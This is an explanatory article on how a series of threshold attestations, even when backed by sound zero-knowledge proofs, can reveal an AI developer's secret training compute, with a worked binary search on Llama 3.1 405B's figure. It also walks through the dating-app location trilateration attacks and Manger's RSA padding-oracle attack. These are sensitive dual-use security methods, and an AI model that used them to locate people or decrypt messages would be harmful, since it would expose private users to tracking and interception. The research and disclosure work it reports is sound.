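# Cumulative leakage from repeated threshold attestations about AI compute and capability

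## Threshold attestations and what a zero-knowledge proof leaves visible

A threshold attestation is a verified statement that a hidden value is or is not above a stated number. In AI governance, the hidden value is most often a model's training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. An attestation can establish whether a rule applies to a model without disclosing the exact figure. It can be made with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Although one attestation reveals little about the hidden value, a series of them can reveal it almost exactly, even when every proof is flawless.

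Suppose a developer's latest training run used 4×10^25 FLOP, and the developer would rather not publish that number. An inspector asks whether the run used at most 10^26 FLOP, and the developer proves that it did. Later the inspector asks about 5×10^25, and the developer proves that the run used less than that too. The inspector then asks about 3×10^25, and the developer proves that the run used more. The inspector now knows that the run used between 3×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP. A guess at the midpoint of that range is off by at most 10^25 FLOP, whereas a midpoint guess after the first proof could have been off by as much as 5×10^25.

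The developer is the prover, who holds the hidden value and makes the attestation, and the inspector is the verifier, who checks it. The transcript is the full list of questions and answers that an observer has seen so far. Compute thresholds of this kind already exist in law. As Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the EU AI Act puts requirements on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

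A capability threshold works the same way but uses a measure of what the model can do instead of compute. That measure might be a benchmark score or the pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text before its later training stages. A lower loss means a stronger model. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

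A rival could use an exact compute figure to estimate a developer's budget, efficiency and schedule. Budget is the easiest to estimate. A note in One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* records Anthropic's remark that its Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which links a compute threshold to a price. To estimate efficiency, the rival also needs the model's test scores. In an essay that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls an improvement in method a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of two, a 40% score on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Comparing a model's compute with its scores therefore gives some indication of how good the developer's secret methods are. To estimate the schedule, the rival needs a guess about hardware. If it believes the developer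 has 25,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, it can calculate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 116 days and one of 4×10^25 about 46. People do make such inferences, even without an exact figure. In December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of its Claude models of that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, used that statement and guesses about prices and hardware to halve an estimate of the computing power behind one group of Claude models, from 50,000 chips' worth to 25,000. How much a rival would gain in practice is harder to judge. Anthropic volunteered the statement, though Kaplan also remarks that laboratories rarely share data of this kind.

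### Committing to a number and proving its range

Before proving anything about a hidden number, the prover has to fix it. A commitment does this. It is a short string that the prover computes from the number and some fresh randomness and then hands over. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs, give the two properties that it needs. It must be hiding, so that nobody can tell from the string which number is inside, and binding, so that the prover cannot later open the same string to a different number. The most common choice in range proofs is the Pedersen commitment,

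y = g^C · h^r,

where C is the hidden number, r is the randomness, and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody knows how to write h as a power of g.

A range proof then shows that the committed number lies in a stated interval. The verifier knows the commitment y and the bounds u and v. Only the prover knows C and r, and it proves that it knows a pair for which y = g^C · h^r and u ≤ C ≤ v.

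The usual method goes through binary digits. Count compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so that the developer's hidden number is C = 40 and the first threshold is 100. If C is not above 100, the gap 100 − C is not negative. Anyone can compute a commitment to that gap without knowing C, by dividing g^100 by y. The prover writes the gap, here 60, as seven binary digits, 0111100, commits to each digit separately, and proves two things:

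- Each committed digit b is really 0 or 1. One way is to commit to a second number a and prove that a·b = 0 and a + b = 1. If b is not 0, the first equation forces a to be 0, and the second then forces b to be 1.
- The digits, weighted by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, add up to the committed gap.

Seven binary digits can only make a number from 0 to 127. If the run had used 120 units, the gap would have been −20, which in this arithmetic wraps round to an enormous number that can't be written in seven digits, so the proof would have failed. A second proof of the same form, applied to C itself, rules out a negative count. To prove that the run was above 30 units, the prover does the same with C − 31. Christ and colleagues point out that, with commitments of this type, a check on any interval reduces to checks on ranges that start at zero.

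The range proof only establishes facts about the number inside the commitment, not whether that number is the true compute of a real training run. Establishing that takes another mechanism, such as a proof that covers the training itself or a tamper-proof processor that counts the operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a processor still needs research and development before it could resist adversaries as well as governance would require. The rest of the argument assumes that the committed number is accurate.

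### What the zero-knowledge guarantee covers

In cryptography, a proof has a public statement and a private witness. Here the statement is "the number inside commitment y is not above 100". The witness is the information that makes the statement true and that the prover uses to prove it, in this case C and r. *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds proofs of training for a family of decision-tree models, gives the standard wording of the guarantee, which is that the exchange leaks nothing except that a witness for the statement exists.

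"Leaks nothing" needs a definition, since a verifier may have known a good deal beforehand. The accepted one uses a simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives the statement but not the witness. Write x for the statement, w for the witness and z for whatever the verifier already knows. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, honest or not, and every true statement x,

what the verifier ends up with after talking to a prover who holds w ≈ what the simulator produces from x and z,

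where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. The reasoning behind this, as Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It*, is that whatever the verifier can learn from the prover it could have produced alone, by running the simulator.

Lindell's main example shows how a simulator, an algorithm without the witness, can produce a convincing exchange. A prover wants to show that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every point, the verifier picks one line, and the prover opens the two commitments at its ends. A prover with no valid colouring has at least one bad line, and many rounds will almost surely expose it. The simulator, which also has no valid colouring, guesses which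 line the verifier will pick and commits to two different random colours at its ends and to zeros everywhere else. If the guess is wrong, it rewinds the verifier to the start of the round and tries again. The result looks just like a real exchange, in which all the commitments stay sealed except two, which open to different random colours. A cheating prover cannot use this method because it cannot rewind a real verifier.

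For a threshold attestation, the simulator receives the commitment, the threshold and the fact that the number C is not above the threshold, but not C itself. The zero-knowledge guarantee therefore ensures that the exchange reveals nothing beyond those three inputs. It does not limit how much the inputs themselves reveal.

A zero-knowledge proof can reveal a great deal through the statement it proves, depending on how that statement is written. In the system described in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, the model and the data stay hidden, but the verifier receives the specification of the training algorithm, including the number of steps, the architecture and the batch size. The verifier can then roughly calculate the training compute, without a threshold question, by multiplying the steps by the batch size and by the operations the architecture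 needs per example. Capability proofs raise the same issue. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that certify that a committed version of a model reaches a claimed value on inputs the auditor chooses, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this for language models, with the value of a measure such as the loss in the public statement. The proof hides the weights but discloses the score in full. A developer who wanted to disclose only that the score was on the permitted side of a threshold would have to commit to the score and attach a range proof.

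### Many proofs in a row

Under the original 1985 definition of zero knowledge, repeating a proof can reveal something that no single run does, because the definition ignores what a verifier may have learned from earlier runs. In *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers*, Birrell and Vadhan (2009) describe a known protocol that satisfies the definition when run once but not when run twice in sequence. That counterexample requires a prover with unlimited computing power. Birrell and Vadhan show that with efficient provers, a protocol that meets the 1985 definition still meets it after any constant number of repetitions on the same statement.

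The modern definition removes the problem by including z, the verifier's prior knowledge. In *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Goldreich and Oren proved that zero-knowledge under this definition is closed under sequential composition, meaning that a sequence of such proofs is itself zero-knowledge. Their argument chains the simulators. The first simulates the first exchange from the first statement. Its output is added to the verifier's prior knowledge, which the second simulator uses along with the second statement to simulate the second exchange, and so on. Replacing one real exchange with a simulated one makes an undetectable difference, and the total difference remains undetectable over any feasible number of proofs.

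The chain needs no witness at any point, but it does need every statement. After k proofs the verifier has learned nothing beyond

x₁ and x₂ and … and x_k,

and it has learned all of that. For thresholds the conjunction takes a simple form. Let L be the highest threshold that the prover has shown the value to be above, and U the lowest that the prover has shown it not to exceed. Then L < C ≤ U. In the developer's case, whole units of 10^24 FLOP leave 101 possible values after the first answer (0 to 100), 51 after the second and 20 after the third (31 to 50). A fourth question at 80 would have added nothing, since the second answer already implies the reply, whereas one at 40 would have halved what was left, and a verifier free to choose can go on halving.

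Making a fresh commitment for each question does not help the prover, because the verifier can still combine the answers if it knows that they concern the same run.

Christ and colleagues note that the first range proof appeared in *Gradual and Verifiable Release of a Secret*, by Brickell, Chaum and colleagues. The protocol let a party deliberately release a secret number one bit at a time, and anyone could check each bit as it arrived. A developer who answers a series of threshold questions may unintentionally do something similar as the answers accumulate.

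### Flaws, side channels and true statements

A hidden value can escape from an attestation scheme in three ways, and they call for quite different remedies.

One is a flaw in the proof system. The colouring simulator works only if the commitments stay sealed, as Lindell stresses, and a verifier who could break them would see the colours. A verifier could also learn C if the developer drew the randomness r from a predictable source, by computing g^C · h^r for every plausible C and seeing which one matched. Other flaws harm the verifier. Some range proofs depend on a setup that uses secret numbers, and they lose their security if anyone keeps those numbers, as Mysten Labs' *Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (2023) explains. A prover who had them might be able to prove false statements. Better cryptography and more careful engineering deal with all of these flaws.

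Another is a side channel, where information escapes through how the prover produces or delivers a proof rather than through its contents. Timing is the obvious example. Mysten Labs describes a simple range proof in which the prover applies a scrambling function, called a hash, once for every unit by which the value exceeds the threshold. With compute in units of 10^18 FLOP, a developer 10^25 FLOP over the threshold has to compute ten million hashes, and a verifier who measures the delay accurately could estimate the margin. Proof size is a less obvious example. In the scheme of Garg and colleagues, the proof grows in proportion to the number of training records, and in some older methods it grows with the whole computation. An outsider who sees only the file size may therefore learn something about the scale of the run, though a verifier who already has the specification learns nothing new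 from it. Padding every proof to a fixed size and sending every answer after a fixed delay would close both channels, but it would use more bandwidth and make answers slower.

The remaining leakage comes from the content of the true statements, and this is the leakage that accumulates over a series of threshold attestations. Stronger commitments and padding cannot reduce it, because it does not come from the proofs. If the developer and the inspector instead used a referee they both fully trusted, who read the training logs in private and reported only "above" or "not above", the inspector would be left with the same 20 values after the same three questions.

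## Recovering a fixed value from yes-or-no answers

A verifier who can choose the thresholds learns most through binary search, which places each threshold in the middle of the values still possible, so that either answer rules out half of them.

For training compute the middle should lie on a logarithmic scale, because what matters is the size of an error in proportion to the value. An error of 10^25 FLOP is gross for a run of 2×10^25 and trifling for a run of 10^27. If the value lies between A and B, the logarithmic midpoint is √(A·B), which is as many times larger than A as it is smaller than B. An answer there replaces the ratio B/A with its square root. After k answers, the top of the remaining range divided by the bottom is

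(B/A)^(1/2^k).

Suppose the verifier wants the top to exceed the bottom by no more than a fraction w, say 0.1 for 10%. The number of answers it needs is

k = log₂( ln(B/A) / ln(1 + w) ), rounded up to a whole number.

### Seven questions about a known model

Meta reported using 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. Suppose this figure were secret and a verifier knew only that it lay between 10^25 and 10^27. The verifier first tests a threshold of 10^26, the logarithmic midpoint, and after each answer tests the logarithmic midpoint of the remaining range. In the table, thresholds and ranges are in units of 10^25 FLOP, and the width is the percentage by which the top of the range exceeds the bottom.

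| Question | Threshold | Answer | Range left | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | not above | 1.00 to 10.00 | 900% |
| 2 | 3.16 | above | 3.16 to 10.00 | 216% |
| 3 | 5.62 | not above | 3.16 to 5.62 | 78% |
| 4 | 4.22 | not above | 3.16 to 4.22 | 33% |
| 5 | 3.65 | above | 3.65 to 4.22 | 15% |
| 6 | 3.92 | not above | 3.65 to 3.92 | 7.5% |
| 7 | 3.79 | above | 3.79 to 3.92 | 3.7% |

A verifier who now guesses the logarithmic midpoint, 3.85×10^25, is 1.4% too high. Meta gave its figure to only two significant digits, so the true value could be anywhere between 3.75×10^25 and 3.85×10^25, a range 2.7% wide. An eighth answer would narrow the verifier's range to 1.8%, less than the range Meta's rounding leaves.

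The logarithmic scale narrows the range faster here. A verifier who halved the range on a linear scale would start by asking about 50.5×10^25, use the first five questions to lower the upper bound, and end after seven with a range of 3.32 to 4.09×10^25, which is 23% wide.

Starting with a wide range adds few questions. If the verifier had known only that the value lay between 10^23 and 10^27, it would have needed one more question to reach the same precision. A good initial estimate can save more questions than that. The final range depends on only two answers, that the value was above 3.79×10^25 and that it was not above 3.92×10^25. The other five only helped the verifier find those thresholds. A verifier that already suspected a figure near 3.85×10^25 could have asked those two questions immediately.

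No method can guarantee more from seven yes-or-no answers than binary search does. Seven answers can form 2^7 = 128 patterns, so the verifier can distinguish at most 128 cases, and binary search distinguishes all 128.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The verifier in the example asked adaptive queries, choosing each threshold based on the earlier answers. If it had to name all seven thresholds before hearing any answer, and spaced them evenly on the logarithmic scale, they would fall at 1.78, 3.16, 5.62, 10, 17.8, 31.6 and 56.2×10^25 FLOP. The verifier would then learn which of eight bins held the value. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is the bin from 3.16 to 5.62×10^25 FLOP, the same range the adaptive verifier had found after three questions.

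k fixed thresholds separate k + 1 bins, while k adaptive ones can separate 2^k. A verifier would need 127 fixed questions to match seven adaptive ones. The gap widens quickly when the verifier asks for more precision, as these figures show for the same starting range of 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

| Width of the final range | Adaptive questions | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a factor of two) | 3 | 6 |
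| 10% | 6 | 48 |
| 1% | 9 | 462 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 4,607 |

Fixed thresholds waste questions because their answers overlap. For example, "not above 10" also settles the questions at 17.8, 31.6 and 56.2. Other kinds of question do not have this weakness. If the 128 small ranges are numbered from 0 to 127, starting at the bottom, the Llama figure falls in number 37, which is 0100101 in binary. These digits match the column of answers in the first table, with 1 for "above" and 0 for "not above". A verifier could therefore have learned the same thing from seven questions fixed in advance, each asking whether a particular binary digit of the range's number was 1. A prover who has committed to a number digit by digit could prove such statements easily. The limit of eight bins therefore holds only if every question is a plain threshold.

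Thresholds fixed in advance can reveal as much as adaptively chosen ones if there are enough of them. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a general version of this, showing that the most an observer can ever learn is the same for both kinds of questioning. For example, a developer who publishes answers at 127 closely spaced thresholds reveals as much as one who answers seven adaptive questions.

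### The order of the questions and the number of askers

The order of the answers does not affect what the verifier can infer from the full set, because only the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound limit the value's range. Order matters only while the verifier is still choosing what to ask.

Dividing the questions among several verifiers also makes no difference if they share the answers. Suppose one regulator had asked the odd-numbered Llama questions and another the even-numbered ones, seven in all. The first would know that the value lay between 3.79 and 5.62×10^25 FLOP, a range 49% wide, and the second that it lay between 3.16 and 3.92×10^25, a range 24% wide. Together they would narrow it to between 3.79 and 3.92×10^25, the same 3.7% range as a single verifier. A developer that considered only what it had told each regulator separately would badly underestimate their combined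 knowledge.

The two regulators can search as well as a single verifier only if they share each answer before either chooses the next threshold. If they pool their answers only at the end, each can adapt its questions only to the answers it has received itself. The regulator with four questions can then separate 16 bins, using 15 boundaries, and the one with three can separate 8, using 7. Together, these 22 boundaries separate at most 23 bins, compared with 128 for a single verifier asking all seven questions. A developer who publishes its attestations removes this limit, because anyone can read the previous answer before asking the next question.

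### Occasional wrong answers

One false answer can make the result of a plain binary search badly wrong. Suppose the developer had mistakenly answered "above" to the first question, about 10^26 FLOP, and answered the rest truthfully. All six later thresholds would have been higher than 10^26, so every later reply would have been "not above". The verifier would have settled on a value between 10^26 and 1.04×10^26 FLOP, more than two and a half times the true value.

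A range proof almost rules out isolated false answers. But if the committed number is wrong, every answer will agree with it, and the verifier will recover the wrong number very precisely. Isolated false answers are a risk when the attestation is only a signed statement or when someone reads the answer off a log by hand. They also occur in capability tests whose results vary between runs.

If at most one answer may be false, the verifier can protect itself by ignoring the tightest bound on each side and using the next one. In the Llama transcript, the second-highest threshold answered "above" is 3.65×10^25 FLOP, and the second-lowest answered "not above" is 4.22×10^25 FLOP. The value therefore lies between these two thresholds even if any one of the seven answers is false. This widens the range from 3.7% to 15%, which is still a good estimate. The method works much less well on the transcript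 with the false first answer, because only that answer supports its lower bound. A careful verifier would notice this and ask about 10^26 FLOP again.

Mathematicians have worked out how many extra questions such caution requires. In the Rényi–Ulam game, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam later reinvented, one player thinks of a number and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, but up to an agreed number of the answers may be lies. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number up to a million if one answer may be a lie. Andrzej Pelc proved that it takes 25, compared with 20 when there are no lies. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

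The lower limit comes from counting. Take any one hidden number and q questions. The responder can produce q + 1 different strings of answers for it, one entirely true and one for each place where the single lie might fall. No string may serve for two different numbers, or the questioner could not tell them apart, and there are only 2^q strings in all. For n possible numbers, then,

n · (q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

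With n = 128, ten questions are too few, since 128 × 11 = 1,408 is more than 1,024. Eleven pass the test, since 128 × 12 = 1,536 is less than 2,048. Finding the value therefore takes at least eleven answers if one of them may be false, compared with seven if all are true.

That count allows questions of any form. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, studied the case in which every question is a threshold. By their bounds, finding one of 128 values takes 11 or 12 questions if one answer may be false, 14 to 16 if two may be, and 17 to 20 if three may be. Cicalese and Rossi (2017), in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game*, point out that threshold questions cannot always reach the counting limit, even with a single false answer, whereas questions about whether the number falls in a chosen interval can, with at most a few exceptions.

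The strategy behind these numbers is a weighted binary search. Suppose at most one answer may be false and j questions remain. The verifier gives a weight of j + 1 to each value that fits every answer so far, because the false answer could be any of the j remaining ones, or there may be none. It gives a weight of 1 to each value that contradicts exactly one answer and discards values that contradict two. It then places the next threshold where the two possible answers would leave equal weight. In the Llama search, the first threshold is still 10^26 FLOP. After the answer "not above", the 64 ranges above 10^26 remain possible at low weight, which raises the next threshold from 3.2×10^25 to about 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

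A developer has more reason to deny crossing a threshold than to claim it falsely, so the verifier might be able to trust every "above". Rivest and colleagues found that this saves very few questions. For large n, the verifier needs about log₂ n + E·log₂ log₂ n questions when E answers may be false, whether or not it can trust every "above". A few false answers therefore do little to hide the value. In the 128-value case, each false answer that the verifier has to allow for adds between three and five questions.

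### Locating people through distance filters

Researchers have tried threshold searches on dating apps that match people by location. The app has each user's location but shows others only a rounded distance, or shows no distance and only lets them filter out anyone beyond a chosen radius. An attacker can send the app false positions for their own account and watch how the display changes.

Heaton (2021), *Vulnerability in Bumble dating app reveals any user's exact location*, uses a comic story to explain a real flaw. Bumble calculated the exact distance between two users and rounded it down to whole miles before showing it. The attacker places an account in the target's city and moves it south 0.01 of a degree at a time, checking the displayed distance after each step. When the display changes from 4 miles to 5, the attacker moves the account back one step and continues in steps of 0.001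 of a degree until the display changes again. The target is then almost exactly 5 miles away, on a circle of that radius around the account. Two more searches from other starting points give two more circles, and the three meet at the target. Heaton's bug report to the company, *Exfiltrating a victim's exact location (to within 5m)* (filed as robertheaton, 2021), gives the accuracy as about 5 metres.

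Binary search, which halves the distance each time, would have been quicker. Within a tenth of a degree, it would take seven checks, while coarse and then fine steps can take about 20. But Bumble temporarily stopped accepting new positions from accounts that asked too often or moved too far, and small steps were less likely to trigger that limit. The limit slowed development of the attack but did not prevent it. Heaton reported the flaw on 15 June 2021 and Bumble deployed a fix on 18 June.

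*Swipe Left for Identity Theft*, a 2024 study by Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues from KU Leuven in Belgium, examined 15 apps with at least 10 million downloads each, using the versions current in January 2023 and only accounts the researchers had created. Bumble was again among the apps that revealed users' locations, this time through its distance filter, which still used exact distances despite the fix. The researchers placed their account near the target, set the filter to a fixed radius and moved away until the target dropped out of the results. At each step, the app showed them only whether the target was inside the radius. Three such searches in different directions gave three exact distances, from which they could calculate the target's location.

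The filter attack worked on Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily, although Hinge and Hily display no distances. Two more apps leaked locations in other ways. On happn, the researchers could use rounded distances, much as Heaton had. Grindr gave out distances precise enough to place a user within a square of about 111 metres. When a user hid their distance in the settings, the researchers still recovered it through a threshold search, repeatedly changing the minimum distance in their search requests. Seven of the other nine apps withstood the attacks because they used a town centre or a coarse grid instead of the exact position. The researchers could not test the remaining two.

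Dhondt and colleagues sent their findings to all 15 companies. Twelve acknowledged them, and nine of those discussed the leaks in detail and said they had deployed fixes. A news release from the researchers' university, KU Leuven's *You share more than you know* (2024), adds that most of the companies acted quickly and that the fixes covered the leaks of exact location. According to SC Media's *Location pointing vulnerability prevalent in dating apps*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the attack could locate a user to within two metres, and the apps stopped it by rounding the coordinates. Bukhteyev's *The Illusion of Privacy* (2024) describes a way to locate users of Hornet, which was not one of the 15 apps, to within 10 metres even when they had hidden their distance.

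### Decrypting a message through one comparison

The same kind of search can break encryption. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, a message is a number m, and the encrypted message is the remainder after dividing m^e by n, where e and n are public. *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (Manger, 2001) analyses a standard that pads each message so that m is always smaller than a known bound B. A server that receives an encrypted message recovers the number, checks that it is below B, and then checks that the padding is intact. A tampered message will almost always fail one of these checks, and the standard requires the same error message in both cases. An attacker who can nevertheless tell which check failed learns whether the number is below B.

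Although the bound B is fixed, the attacker can test the hidden number m against as many thresholds as it needs by rescaling m. Multiplying the encrypted message by f^e makes the server recover the remainder of f·m after division by n, instead of m. If 2m is not below B, then m is at least B/2. If 2m is below B, the attacker tries 4m, then 8m, and so on until the answer changes, which locates m to within a factor of two. The attacker then looks for a multiple of m just large enough to pass n, where the remainder starts again from zero. From there it picks each new multiple so that the answer cuts the remaining range roughly in half, until only one number is left.

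For a key of 1,024 bits, m can take about 2^1016 values, so no search could be sure of finding it in fewer than 1,016 answers. Manger's attack takes about 1,100, and about 2,200 for a key of 2,048 bits. Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack, the best known on the previous version of the padding, needed roughly a million. Manger reports no trial against a live system, and the argument that real systems were at risk rests on how easily an attacker could tell the two errors apart. A stray capital letter in one of the messages would be enough, as would a system log that records more detail than the reply. An attacker could also use timing, by attaching a 10-megabyte parameter that many servers would process only after the number had passed the size check. The resulting delay would be long enough to measure with a wristwatch.

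### Free questions and costly ones

These attackers could ask as often as they liked with almost no effort, because the apps replied automatically, as would a vulnerable decryption server. The people whose locations leaked had no sign that anyone was searching. A developer asked for an attestation is in a stronger position, because it sees every threshold before it answers and can refuse. In the Llama example, the last four thresholds are 4.22, 3.65, 3.92 and 3.79×10^25 FLOP, and a developer that knew the true figure would notice that they were converging on it.

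A verifier can make the pattern harder to see by spreading its questions over time. Several verifiers can also divide the questions among themselves, as the two regulators did. Using round numbers attracts less attention and sacrifices little precision. For example, five questions about 10, 5, 3, 4 and 3.5×10^25 FLOP, in that order, narrow the Llama figure to between 3.5 and 4×10^25.

The work needed for each attestation is a less certain protection, because it depends on the design of the scheme. If every attestation required a new inspection of the training logs, or a new proof covering the whole training run, seven of them might take too much work for anyone to demand. But if the developer has already committed to a verified figure, each further threshold needs only a short range proof about that commitment, which takes little work.

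The attacks also differ in how many answers they need. Manger's attack on RSA has to recover more than a thousand binary digits exactly, while an observer of AI companies would need only an estimate within a few percent. If questions were limited to one a month, the RSA attack would take about 90 years, while the search for Llama's training compute would take seven months.

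## Measuring what a series of answers leaks

How much a developer gives away depends on where the thresholds are placed as well as on how many questions it answers. Seven answers located Llama's training compute to within a few percent, but with badly placed thresholds they could have left an observer almost as uncertain as before. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security theory, measures how much each answer reveals by comparing what an observer knows about a secret before and after the answer. Researchers developed it for programs that have to disclose something about a secret, such as a password checker, which rules out a guess each time it rejects one. A threshold attestation likewise takes a hidden value and returns "above" or "not above".

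### Beliefs before and after an answer

The theory starts from a secret x, which takes one of finitely many values, and a prior π, which gives the probability the observer assigns to each value before seeing an answer. A channel is a table with a row for each value and a column for each answer, where the entry C(x, y) is the probability that value x produces answer y. If a sound proof backs the attestation, the channel is deterministic, meaning that each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, because the value determines the answer.

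An observer who knows the prior and the channel updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

p(y) = Σₓ π(x) · C(x, y)

p(x | y) = π(x) · C(x, y) / p(y).

Here p(y) is the overall probability of getting the answer y, and the probabilities p(x | y) make up the posterior, the observer's beliefs after seeing y. For a deterministic channel, the observer deletes every value that the answer rules out and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to one.

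This example uses the 128 small ranges from the Llama search, each 3.7% wide, which together cover 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. It treats each range as one value and assumes that the observer thinks all 128 are equally likely. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a median cut, with 64 values on each side. A threshold of 9.65×10^26 FLOP is a top cut, which separates the highest value from the other 127.

### Entropy, guesses and vulnerability

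The oldest measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H(π) = Σₓ π(x) · log₂(1/π(x)),

which is roughly the number of binary digits that someone would need, on average, to send the value in the most economical code. For 128 equally likely values it is 7 bits. Shannon leakage is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors, with each posterior weighted by the probability of its answer. After the median cut 64 values remain whatever the answer, so the entropy falls to 6 bits and the leakage is 1 bit. After the top cut the entropy falls to zero with probability 1/128 and to log₂ 127, or 6.989 bits, with probability 127/128. The average is 6.934, so the top cut leaks only 0.066 bits.

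Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), argued that this figure can badly understate the danger. Suppose a secret number has 64 binary digits and every value is equally likely. One program prints the entire secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. A second program always prints the last nine digits. By Shannon's measure the second is slightly worse, leaking 9 bits against 8.2. Yet an attacker who sees the output can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight with the first program, and only one time in 2^55 with the second.

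Smith therefore proposed measuring the attacker's chance of success directly. Bayes vulnerability is the probability of guessing the secret correctly in one try. An observer with a single guess names the most likely value, so

V(π) = maxₓ π(x)

beforehand, and afterwards

V(π, C) = Σ_y p(y) · maxₓ p(x | y).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of V after the answer divided by V before it. For the 128 values, V is 1/128 before any question. After the median cut it is 1/64. After the top cut it is 1/128 × 1 + 127/128 × 1/127, which is also 1/64, so each cut leaks exactly 1 bit by this measure.

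Guessing entropy suits an observer who can keep trying. It is the expected number of guesses until the right one, if the observer starts with the most likely value and works down:

G(π) = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + …, where p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on.

Over 128 equally likely values it is 64.5 guesses. The median cut brings it down to 32.5, and the top cut only to 63.5.

These figures compare four possible cuts of the 128 values, with thresholds in units of 10^25 FLOP.

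| Threshold | Values above it | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Fall in expected guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 31.6 | 32 | 0.81 | 1 | 24 |
| 75.0 | 8 | 0.34 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 96.5 | 1 | 0.066 | 1 | 0.99 |

Min-entropy leakage is the same in every row because, when the values are equally likely, it depends only on the number of possible answers. The observer chooses one value to guess for each answer, and the guess is correct if the secret is that value. With no question, the observer can guess correctly for only one of the 128 values, and a two-way question raises this to two, wherever the threshold is set.

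Whether that makes min-entropy leakage too crude depends on the attacker. Smith compares the program that prints the whole secret one time in eight with a program that always prints all but the last three binary digits, and finds almost the same min-entropy leakage for both. An attacker with several guesses would do better against the second program, since eight guesses are sure to find the missing digits. An attacker who would set off an alarm with a wrong guess might prefer the first, because they could wait until it printed the secret. Smith concedes that no single number can measure all of these threats, but defends one-guess vulnerability as a basic concern that suits general use.

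### The answer that actually came

The average leakage over all possible answers helps a developer decide whether to accept a question. Once the developer answers, the average no longer describes how much it has leaked. If the answer to the top cut is "above", the observer knows the exact value and has gained all 7 bits. If it is "not above", the observer has ruled out one of the 128 possible values.

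Dynamic leakage is the leakage of the particular answer that came. Chu, Hashimoto and Seki (2019), in *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage*, define it for deterministic systems as

−log₂ p(y),

so that an answer leaks more the less likely it was. With equally likely values this equals log₂ of the number of values at the start divided by the number still possible. For the top cut it is 7 bits for "above" and 0.011 bits for "not above". Weighting these by their probabilities gives back the Shannon leakage of 0.066 bits. Worst-case leakage takes the most revealing answer instead of the average, and is therefore 7 bits for the top cut and 1 bit for the median cut.

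Chu and colleagues illustrate the point with a short program that receives a secret number from 0 to 255. If the number is below 16, the program adds 8 and prints the result. Otherwise it prints 8. An output of 8 leaks 0.087 bits, and any other output leaks all 8 bits. The average is about 0.55 bits, so someone who relied on the average would judge the program fairly safe.

Dynamic leakage adds up over a series of attestations. The probability of a whole transcript is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so the logarithms sum. A developer can therefore keep a running total. The next table shows this total for the five round-number questions about Llama (10, 5, 3, 4 and 3.5×10^25 FLOP), assuming the observer initially spread probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. "Expected" is the Shannon leakage the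 developer could have calculated before answering.

| Threshold (10^25 FLOP) | Answer | Range left | Expected (bits) | Actual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not above | 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | not above | 1 to 5 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 3 | above | 3 to 5 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| 4 | not above | 3 to 4 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3.5 | above | 3.5 to 4 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The five answers leaked 5.1 bits in total, slightly more than the developer would have expected. A yes-or-no question leaks at most 1 bit on average, but two of these answers leaked more than that.

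Chu and colleagues set three requirements for a measure of this kind. It should never be negative, and it should agree with the established measures in simple cases. It should also not depend on which secret value is the true one, beyond what the answer already shows, because otherwise a system manager who reacted to the measured leakage might give the secret away. Applying the measure requires counting the secret values that fit the answer. For thresholds this is a subtraction, but for a long program it can be very hard. Chu, Hashimoto and Seki (2019), in *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage*, therefore split a program into parts that run one after another and combine the counts, using upper and lower bounds where an exact count would take too long.

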